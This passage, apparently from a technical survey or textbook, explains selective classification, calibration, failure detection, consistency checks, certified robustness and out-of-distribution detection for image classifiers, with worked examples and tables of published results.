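### Coverage and selective risk

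Selective classification is the general name for letting a classifier decline some cases. If $g(x)$ is its confidence and $t$ the threshold, then

$$\text{coverage} = P\bigl(g(X) \ge t\bigr), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P\bigl(\hat{y}(X) \ne Y \mid g(X) \ge t\bigr)$$

Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold varies. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) gives examples from ImageNet. At a 2% error rate, the vision transformer ViT-L/16-384 can answer 61.9% of the images, while ViT-B/32-SAM can answer only 36.2%. People would have to review the remaining 38% or 64%.

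The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages. The table shows three classifiers that each get three of five predictions right.

| Predictions, most confident first | Selective risk as coverage rises from 20% to 100% | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.20 |
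| Wrong, right, right, right, wrong | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.50 |

A random order would have an average AURC of 0.40. Since AURC also depends on accuracy, Cattelan and Silva rescale it so that the best possible order scores 0 and a random one scores 1. On this scale, the classifier in the second row scores 0.25.

The last row shows a weakness of AURC. One error is at the top and the other at the bottom, so a randomly chosen correct prediction outranks a randomly chosen wrong one half the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, the same as chance, but the AURC is worse than chance. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes this heavy weight on confident errors and proposes instead averaging the share of all cases that the classifier both answers and gets wrong. By that measure the last row scores 0.24, the same as a random order. AURC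 may still suit someone who plans to automate only the few most confident cases, because a single confident error does the most harm there.

### A usable number and a useful order

Chow's rule needs calibrated confidence. If the classifier is calibrated and the threshold is 0.95, at least 95% of the accepted answers are right. The risk-coverage curve, by contrast, depends only on how confidence ranks the cases. If wrong answers rank below right ones, the classifier can keep more cases at the same error rate.

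A score can rank predictions well without being calibrated, and the reverse is also possible, as the two stock-market models of Galil and colleagues showed. For example, squaring every confidence of a calibrated classifier leaves the order of the predictions and the curve unchanged. But with a threshold of 0.95, the system now accepts only predictions with at least a 97.5% chance of being right, so it sends too many cases to review.

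Correcting a model's confidence scores often does not improve how they rank cases. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found that temperature scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the risk-coverage curve or the rates of false alarms and misses. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case on medical exam questions. The model was so overconfident that the fitted temperature was about 48, which compressed confidences between 0.5 and 1 into a range from about 0.50 to 0.62, but the risk-coverage curve again stayed the same.

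The correction still matters if the system uses a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the medical model would have answered some questions itself before the correction but would refer all of them to a person afterwards. If a clinic instead always reviews the least confident 15% of cases, rescaling the confidence scores makes no difference.

A developer can also do without calibration by choosing the threshold that gives the best trade-off between errors and human reviews on labeled held-out cases, because only the order of the confidence scores then matters. But users who weigh errors and reviews differently each need a threshold chosen this way, whereas they can all use the same calibrated scores. Both methods require held-out cases that resemble those in use.

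Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with one that ranks every correct prediction above every error. If a classifier is 80% accurate, this perfect ranking gives no errors up to 80% coverage and 89% accuracy (0.8/0.9) at 90% coverage. Real classifiers fall short partly because they rank their errors badly and partly because some inputs are ambiguous. In tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved ECE but hardly reduced the shortfall, while ensembles of five networks reduced it the most. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for this purpose because it gives many cases the same confidence and leaves their order to chance.

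### How better calibration can hide errors

Failure detection means using a score to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether popular calibration methods help with it. They trained each network three times with each method, and the table shows the average AUROC for ranking right predictions above wrong ones.

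| Training method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.850 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.840 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.853 | 0.845 | 0.829 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.919 | 0.923 | 0.842 |

Every method did worse than ordinary training, although for focal loss the difference was sometimes negligible. Calibration improved in the same experiments. On the first network, mixup lowered ECE from 0.041 to 0.030 and focal loss lowered it to 0.016.

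Better calibration can make failure detection worse. Calibration requires the share of right answers at each confidence level to match that confidence, whereas failure detection requires right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose a network gives 90 right answers a confidence of 0.99 and 10 wrong ones 0.90. Its ECE is 0.099, but a threshold of 0.95 sends all 10 errors to review and nothing else. A method that lowers all 100 confidences to 0.90 brings the ECE to 0, but the system then has to send all 100 cases to review to catch the errors, because every case has the same confidence. Mixup, label smoothing and focal loss have a milder form of this effect, since they lower confidence on right answers too.

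Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found a more specific reason why label smoothing makes confidence less useful for picking out doubtful cases. Training moves each logit according to the difference between the target and the current probability. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class and raises the others. Compared with ordinary training, this pushes the highest logit down if the top class is right and slightly up if it is wrong, so the network loses confidence mainly in its correct predictions.

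When Xia and colleagues allowed only 1% errors on ImageNet, all their networks trained with label smoothing had a coverage close to zero. In a street scene, a network with label smoothing and one without it both mistook part of a sidewalk for road, but only the one with label smoothing was highly confident about it, so a car that relied on its confidence would have had no warning.

These methods do not always make a selective classifier worse. In Zhu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, mixup worsened the AURC of ResNet-110 but improved it for the other three networks, probably because it also made them more accurate. A developer should compare error rates at the coverage the system will use, since AUROC does not account for accuracy.

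### Improving the order

Ao and colleagues reply to Zhu and colleagues that calibration can help failure detection if the method suits the network. Their method gives each class its own temperature, higher for classes with overconfident predictions and lower for underconfident ones. On a smaller version of ImageNet, both this method and ordinary temperature scaling gave higher accuracy than the uncorrected network once the least confident cases had gone to experts. Label smoothing had the highest accuracy with no referrals but fell behind once just 5% of cases were removed. These results support a narrower version of Zhu and colleagues' criticism, limited to methods that lower confidence indiscriminately.

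Zhu and colleagues themselves found a way to improve both properties. They looked for flat minima, which are network weights that can change slightly without much increase in the loss. A right answer survives such changes more easily if its class is well ahead of the others, so flat minima should favor high confidence in right answers. Their method combines two existing techniques:

- Sharpness-aware minimization trains the network to keep its loss low even after a small, unfavorable change to the weights.
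- Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from several points late in training.

With both techniques, AUROC and ECE improved in all eight combinations of network and dataset. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.938 and ECE fell from 0.041 to 0.005. In ordinary training, AUROC fell in the last phase while accuracy was still rising, and the method prevented this drop.

Cattelan and Silva improved the order without retraining. With $\bar{z}$ for the average of an input's logits, their best score is

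$$g(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k - \bar{z}}{\bigl(\sum_k |z_k - \bar{z}|^r\bigr)^{1/r}}$$

The score measures how large the top logit is relative to the overall size of the logits. The power $r$ is chosen to give the lowest AURC on held-out images, and fewer than 500 labeled images are enough for ImageNet. Xia and colleagues found that the score also undoes most of the harm from label smoothing by lowering the confidence of predictions with very high top logits.

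The new score clearly helped 58 of 84 ImageNet classifiers. One was EfficientNet-V2-XL, the accurate network that could not exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage before but reached 98% accuracy at 55.3% coverage with the new score. For the other 26 classifiers, including VGG16, the largest softmax probability was already about as good as any alternative. After the adjustment, the most accurate classifiers were nearly always the best selective classifiers too, so the conflict that Galil and colleagues had found between accuracy and safe abstention mostly disappeared.

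The poor rankings came mainly from networks with low confidence, which suggests that underconfidence is a bigger problem for failure detection than overconfidence. The new score is not a probability, so it cannot go directly into Chow's rule. A developer could convert it to a probability by fitting Platt scaling on held-out predictions, each labeled right or wrong. This would normally keep the predictions in the same order.

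### Temperature scaling can reorder cases

Temperature scaling never changes which class comes first for one input, but it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Consider two inputs with three classes:

| Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2.5, −10 | 0.622 | 0.562 |
| 3, 1.8, 1.8 | 0.624 | 0.477 |

A system that refers the less confident case to a person would refer the first input at a temperature of 1 and the second at a temperature of 2. The first input has one close rival to the top class, while the second has two rivals that are further behind. Raising the temperature reduces the top logit's lead over distant rivals, so the number of distant rivals matters more. With only two classes, confidence depends only on the margin divided by the temperature, so changing the temperature cannot change which input has the lower confidence.

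A fitted temperature can swap many pairs of inputs at once, because it only has to lie past the temperature at which the two inputs in each pair have equal confidence. Rabanser and Papernot conclude from a similar example that such swaps are very rare, because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures, but this does not show that swaps are rare.

The effect of temperature scaling varies widely. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, Cattelan and Silva found that ordinary temperature scaling improved the rescaled AURC from 0.440 to 0.351, and a temperature chosen to minimize AURC improved it to 0.196. For VGG16, neither temperature helped. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a temperature fitted to held-out data slightly worsened AUROC in all six of its tests, lowering it by 0.002 to 0.018. A developer whose classifier has more than two classes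 should therefore recheck the risk-coverage curve after scaling.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single label with a confidence score. The user chooses an error rate $\alpha$, and the set contains the correct label with probability at least $1 - \alpha$.

1. Run the classifier on $n$ labeled cases kept out of training, and give each case a score of 1 minus the probability of its correct class.
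2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the cutoff.
3. For a new input, include every class for which 1 minus its probability does not exceed the cutoff.

With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with probabilities of 0.84 for vehicle, 0.11 for bicycle and 0.04 for pedestrian gets the set {vehicle}. An image with probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 gets {vehicle, bicycle}, and the system can send that image to a person.

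The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally likely, but it does not require calibrated probabilities. Under exchangeability, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Cases drawn independently from the same distribution are exchangeable. Images from a new scanner and hard cases that doctors have picked out for the classifier are generally not exchangeable with the old cases.

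Poor probabilities make the sets larger and less useful. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020), which constructs similar sets, found that they became smaller after temperature scaling. It attributes this to better ordering of the probabilities across inputs.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases, including those the system refers to a person. Suppose a clinic uses $\alpha = 0.1$ for 1,000 patients, and 100 of the sets miss the correct label. If 600 patients get the set {healthy, sick}, which always contains the correct label, then all 100 errors are among the 400 patients who get a single label. The error rate is therefore 25% for the patients on whom the clinic acts without further tests.

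*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by applying the limit to the sets that the user acts on. Its procedure decides for each case whether to report a set and which one, favoring small sets that are likely to be right. It uses labeled cases to adjust these decisions so that the expected share of errors among the reported sets is at most $\alpha$. In the clinic, fewer patients would get a single label and more would be referred. The procedure assumes that old and new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, so it does not protect against a new scanner either.

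### What the reviewer adds

Studies of selective classification usually measure errors only on the cases the classifier decides itself. They don't show whether people handle the referred cases well, or whether seeing the classifier's confidence helps them.

Whether a referral is worthwhile can depend on how the reviewer uses the classifier's output. If the classifier is 90% likely to be right about a case and the costs are the same as before, acting on its label costs 2 on average. A reviewer who judges independently and errs 2% of the time lowers the average cost to 1.4. If the reviewer sees the label with "90%" next to it and simply agrees, the average cost is 3, because the review adds its own cost without correcting any of the classifier's errors. Deference is especially harmful in referred cases because the classifier errs most often on them.

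A hospital can test for this by showing some reviewers the label and confidence from the start and others only after they have recorded their own judgment. It should also check who gets referred. Rabanser and Papernot warn that selective classifiers may decline some groups of people more often than others, and that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext for turning away people it does not want to serve. They recommend reporting results separately for each group and documenting what happens to the cases the classifier declines.

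## What consistency checks add to confidence

The referral rules in the last section depend on confidence, so they miss errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. A consistency check might catch some of these. The system makes several slightly altered copies of an input, runs the classifier on each, and treats any change in the prediction as a warning. Each copy requires another run of the classifier, so the check is only worth using if it finds errors that the referral rules miss.

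Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this in 201 evaluations of image classifiers. They apply six mild changes to each image: a rotation by 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines two measurements:

- Label stability, $S$, is the share of the six copies that keep the original label.
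- Confidence deviation, $D$, is the average change in confidence, whether up or down.

The score is the average of $S$ and $1 - D$. If five of the six copies keep the label and the confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.94)/2, or about 0.89.

### When a flip is possible

Let $z$ be the logits for the original image, $z'$ the logits for an altered copy, and $\Delta = z' - z$ the displacement. The size of the displacement, $\|\Delta\|$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the original image gets label $a$ and the copy gets label $b$. Then $z'_b \ge z'_a$, and the margin $\gamma$ of the original image is at most $z_a - z_b$. It follows that

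$$\gamma \le (z_a - z_b) + (z'_b - z'_a) = \Delta_b - \Delta_a \le |\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b| \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

The last step holds because two numbers with a fixed sum of squares have the largest sum when they are equal. A flip can therefore happen only if the margin is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the size of the displacement.

If the margin is 3 and the displacement is 2, the bound is 2.83, so the label cannot flip. A displacement of 2.2 raises the bound to 3.11, which makes a flip possible but not certain. The label flips if the top logit falls by 1.55 and the second rises by 1.55, but not if both rise by the same amount.

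Whether a label flips therefore depends on the margin and the displacement, and the classifier's ordinary output already contains the margin. Consistency can add information only if the changes tend to affect right and wrong predictions with the same logits differently. Kalita and Singh looked for such a difference in 84 evaluations by sorting the images into ten groups by margin. Within the groups, the size of the displacement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, which is close to chance. On clean images, the labels that flip are mostly those with small margins, which already mark them as doubtful.

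### Results on clean images

The table shows the average AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones. A frozen network keeps the weights it learned on ImageNet, and only a new final layer learns the task.

| Classifiers | Evaluations | Confidence | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
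| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five final layers | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Confidence did better than the consistency score in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the difference was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as much computing time. $D$ counts a change from 70% "dog" to 70% "cat" as no change, which might have been part of the problem. A version that compares all the class probabilities raised the first group's AUROC, but only to 0.828.

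Consistency checks also failed to identify confident errors, which was the reason for trying them. In each evaluation, about 15 of 600 predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90 were wrong. Label stability separated these errors from the correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.508, so the two groups were about equally stable. The margin separated them better, with an AUROC of 0.773.

Averaging the probabilities over altered copies seems to use the extra runs better than counting flips does. With mirrored and slightly shifted copies, the average reached an AUROC of 0.939 for the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence. The two methods tied for the thirteen mixed architectures.

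A separate study, *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025), also found that confidence did better than feature squeezing on clean images. Feature squeezing compares a classifier's output for an image with its outputs for filtered copies. On CIFAR-100, confidence had an AUROC of 0.87 for one network and 0.90 for another, while feature squeezing had 0.85 and 0.86.

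### A certificate against flips

The inequality is more useful as a guarantee. Measuring the displacement for a new image would require running all its altered copies, but Kalita and Singh avoid this with a form of conformal prediction:

1. Run the classifier on $n$ unlabeled images and on the six altered copies of each. For every image, compute $\sqrt{2}$ times its largest displacement. No image with a margin above this value can flip.
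2. Choose an error rate $\beta$, sort these values from lowest to highest, and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\beta)$, rounded up, as the cutoff.
3. Certify a new image if its margin is above the cutoff.

With 1,000 images and $\beta = 0.05$, the cutoff is the 951st smallest value. A certified image can flip only if its own value exceeds the cutoff. If the old and new images are exchangeable, this happens for at most 5% of new images. Each new image needs only one run of the classifier, and none of the images need labels.

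The guarantee held in all 84 evaluations. At $\beta = 0.05$ the method certified 23% of images on average, and the classifiers labeled 98.9% of those correctly, compared with 82.6% of the others. But the guarantee only limits the share of all images that are both certified and flipped, so it is weak when few images are certified. For the convolutional networks, the method certified only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images, so the 5% limit would have held even if all of them had flipped. Actual flips were much rarer, affecting at most 0.3% of images in any evaluation.

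The certificate covers only the six changes used to set the cutoff. It also applies to fewer inputs when they differ from those used to set the cutoff. A cutoff set on clean images certified less than 1% of artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

### Stable but wrong

Consistent but wrong labels were common on OCTMNIST, a collection of retinal scans in four classes. A frozen ResNet-18 labeled 63% of the scans correctly, but it kept its label for 91% of the altered copies.

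Label shift explains part of this. Drusen, deposits under the retina, appeared in 8% of the training scans but 25% of the test scans. The network recognized only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong labels for the rest were as stable as its other labels. Kalita and Singh then corrected the logits of several networks for the true class frequencies. This raised the average share of drusen scans recognized from 14% to 53% and shrank the gap between accuracy and the average consistency score by about 40%. Retraining whole networks narrowed the gap but did not close it.

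Deliberately removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs from the CIFAR-10 training set also produced this problem. A network's recognition rate for those two classes fell from 77% to 9%, but its labels for them still stayed the same under 82% of the mild changes. A clinic that took stable predictions as a sign of accuracy would be misled most about its rarest diseases.

### Noise and attacks

Consistency helps when something has distorted the confidence. Across 19 kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10, adding consistency to confidence helped more where the networks were more overconfident. The consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's under the four kinds of noise, but about 0.04 lower under blur.

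Under noise, blurring was the most useful of the six changes. A score based on blurring alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes afterward probably depended on that noise.

This benefit is hard to use when the corruption is unknown in advance. Kalita and Singh trained a rule to combine consistency with confidence. It improved AUROC by 0.13 under noise when they trained it on labeled images with the same corruption, but by only 0.002 when they used other corruptions, such as blur and weather. They conclude that consistency helps only under a shift that someone has observed and labeled. That is slightly too strict, since the consistency score beat the margin under noise without this training. A developer who knows that a camera is noisy could use the consistency score on its own.

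An adversarial attack can make a classifier assign high confidence to a wrong label. The table shows how well two scores separated clean images from attacked ones for 14 networks when the attacker did not know about the consistency check.

| Largest change per pixel | Confidence | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 4/255 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that attacked images usually scored as more trustworthy than clean ones. At 2/255, the attacked image had the higher confidence in about 63% of pairs, so a system that refers low-confidence cases would tend to accept the attacked images and refer the clean ones. Comparing the network's internal features before and after the mild changes separated attacked from clean images better than the consistency score did, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94.

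How much consistency checks add to confidence depends on the attack. Capelli and colleagues tested two attacks that produce wrong labels with low confidence, and confidence detected these with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96. For two other attacks, which produce wrong labels with high confidence, the AUROC of confidence fell to between 0.50 and 0.56, while feature squeezing, a consistency check, reached 0.81 to 0.91.

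An attacker who knows about the check can also try to make the wrong label stable. Kalita and Singh simulated this attack on four networks, with three levels of emphasis on stability.

| Largest change per pixel | Emphasis on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | None | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | Moderate | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | Strong | 6% | 0.09 |
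| 8/255 | None | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | Moderate | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | Strong | 9% | 0.05 |

With a strong emphasis, the attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, but few attacks still changed the label, so the low AUROC in those rows comes mostly from images that the classifier labeled as before. The moderate setting is more worrying because at 8/255 the attacker still succeeded 86% of the time, and an AUROC of 0.67 is too low for a reliable alarm. Kalita and Singh tried only one form of this attack and do not claim that the check withstands others.

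An attacker can also manipulate confidence without changing any label. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made networks more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones without reducing accuracy, and the attack also worked on ensembles. An attack can lower confidence instead. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a system that uses uncertainty to judge whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker could stop the system from giving any diagnoses by making every case look uncertain.

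Such attacks can ruin calibration. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised the ECE of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 0.037 to 0.472 by changing each pixel by at most 2/255. The predicted labels all stayed the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

### Guarantees for labels under attack

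A defense that stops known attacks may fail against new ones, so some researchers look for guarantees that cover every change up to a given size. The margin inequality gives such a guarantee if the developer can ensure that the logit displacement never exceeds $L$ times the distance between the original and altered images. No change smaller than $\gamma/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can then flip the label. With a margin of $\gamma = 3$ and $L = 1$, the guaranteed distance is 2.12.

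For ordinary networks, the provable value of $L$ is usually so large that the guarantee is useless, so developers build special networks that keep $L$ small. These networks used to have relatively few parameters, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion, and the results kept improving with size.

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy, and return the most common label. If the image changes slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote cannot change much. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the share of votes for the winning class, $p_B$ the share for the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the standard normal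 distribution function. No change smaller than the radius

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the winner. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and two classes, the radius is 0.64 if 90% of the copies agree and 1.16 if 99% do. It measures the total change to the image, as the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 1 allows someone to change one value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each.

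Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least the stated radius. Cohen and colleagues obtained the following results on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel color image by 2/255 moves it a distance of 3.04, which is larger than every radius in the table.

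The guarantee also requires a lot of computation. Certifying one ImageNet image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, compared with 100 copies and 0.15 seconds for a label without a certificate. Each certificate still had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

In randomized smoothing, more noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reduces this conflict by choosing the noise level separately for each image. On CIFAR-10, the method raised certified accuracy by a relative 16% to 20% over earlier methods of this kind at radii from 0.5 to 1. It needs about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

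Neither a certificate nor stability under mild changes shows that a label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out that an image can receive a certificate after an attacker has altered it, and the certificate then protects the attacker's label. They worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other security measures.

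### Guarantees for confidence under attack

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an input, ignoring the confidence of each prediction. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the certified radius is large because 95% of the copies get the same label, even though each prediction has very low confidence.

One remedy is to average the classifier's probabilities over noisy copies of an input and calculate how far an attacker could move that average. In the simpler of two methods for doing this, an average confidence $c$ stays between $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(c) - r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(c) + r/\sigma)$ for every change to the input up to size $r$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If $c$ is 0.90, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $r$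 is 0.25, the range is 0.78 to 0.96.

Emde and colleagues use such ranges to bound how much an attack can damage calibration. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions at confidence 0.90 and nine are right, so its ECE is 0. An attacker who can move each confidence anywhere between 0.78 and 0.96 does the most harm by lowering the nine right answers to 0.78 and raising the wrong one to 0.96. If the two values fall in different bins, the ECE becomes 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.96, or about 0.29.

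The worst Brier score has an exact formula, because the attacker always lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones as far as possible. The worst ECE is harder to find because it also depends on which predictions share a bin. Emde and colleagues search for it numerically and may miss the true maximum, so their ECE result is an estimate rather than a strict guarantee. The calculation includes only images whose labels have a certificate at the same radius.

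The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for networks that had already been through adversarial training. The last column gives results for the better of two methods that continue the training on attacks against calibration.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE found | After calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% to 86% | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 74% to 78% | 0.278 | 0.271 |
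| 0.50 | 56% to 59% | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35% to 38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

The extra training helped at the larger radii, but the ECE could exceed 0.4, which would make the confidence of little use for deciding which cases to refer. On ImageNet, the training made a difference of only 1% to 2%.

*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) avoids the thousands of noisy copies and works with an ordinary trained network. For each confidence bin, it adds three numbers: the calibration gap on clean images, an allowance for sampling error, and the most that an attack could change the confidence. It estimates this change from how fast the confidence changes at each image. The confidence may change faster a short distance away, so the sum is not a proven limit on the calibration gap under attack. The method also treats any change in accuracy under attack as sampling error, although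 an attack that flips predicted labels lowers accuracy systematically.

In tests on eight medical image datasets with a radius of 0.1, the limit held in 90% to 99% of bins, but it was loose, typically differing from the actual gap by 0.3 to 0.6. On three further datasets, where the test images differed from those used to set the limit, it held in as few as 20% to 30% of bins for some networks and attacks.

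## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A deployed classifier will sometimes receive inputs that belong to none of its classes, or that differ so much from its training data that its labels are unreliable. Calibration does not detect these inputs, so developers add a separate anomaly detector, which scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold.

### Why calibration does not find anomalies

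Calibration compares a classifier's confidence with how often its predicted label is right, so it only makes sense for inputs whose correct label is among the classes. For an input of an unknown class, every label is wrong, so the right confidence would be 0. Softmax can't produce a confidence of 0, because the largest of $K$ probabilities that sum to 1 is always at least $1/K$. In the earlier example of a horse in the road, one of the three labels must get a probability of at least $1/3$.

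A developer could count inputs unlike the training data as errors and recalibrate. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.90 to 900 road users, of which it labels 810 correctly, and to 100 animals, all of which it mislabels. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is 81%, so lowering every confidence to 0.81 makes it calibrated again. But the animals still have the same confidence as the road users, so no confidence threshold can separate them. The classifier also becomes miscalibrated if the proportion of animals changes.

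Temperature scaling helps detection only slightly. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 detection methods on near anomalies, which resemble the training data, and far anomalies, which clearly differ from it. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, temperature scaling raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.760 to 0.771 on near anomalies and from 0.852 to 0.876 on far ones.

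### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced as a baseline in 2016. It works to the extent that networks are less confident about unfamiliar inputs.

The energy score uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Apart from a minus sign in the usual definition, it is

$$s(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

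The logits 4, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.844 and an energy score of 4.17. Subtracting 3 from each gives 1, −1 and −2, which have the same confidence but an energy score of only 1.17. If unknown objects tend to produce low logits for every class, the energy score can flag the second input, which confidence cannot distinguish from the first.

A third approach measures distance in feature space:

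1. Run the network on the training examples and record their features, the values in the layer just before the logits.
2. Compute the average features $\mu_k$ of each class and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary around these averages.
3. For a new input with features $h$, compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

$$d(x) = \min_k \sqrt{(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k)}$$

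This distance gives more weight to unusual deviations. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another, unrelated feature has one of 0.5, a deviation of 2 gives a distance of 1 in the first and 4 in the second. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a few odd training examples can inflate the measured variation in some directions, making unknown inputs that lie in those directions seem close. A simpler alternative measures the distance to the nearest training examples.

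Outlier exposure changes the training. The developer collects sample outliers that belong to none of the classes and trains the network to give them equal probabilities for every class. With $x_o$ for an outlier and $\alpha$ for the weight of the second term, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \log \frac{1/K}{p_k(x_o)}$$

If the classes are cat, dog and truck and the outlier is a school bus, predicted probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 give a KL divergence, KL(uniform ‖ predicted), of 0.93, while equal probabilities give 0. After training, the largest softmax probability is the score.

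The table shows the AUROC of these scores for ResNet-18 networks in the OpenOOD comparison. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.909 |
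| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 | 0.619 | 0.747 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.816 | 0.932 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.883 | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.890 |

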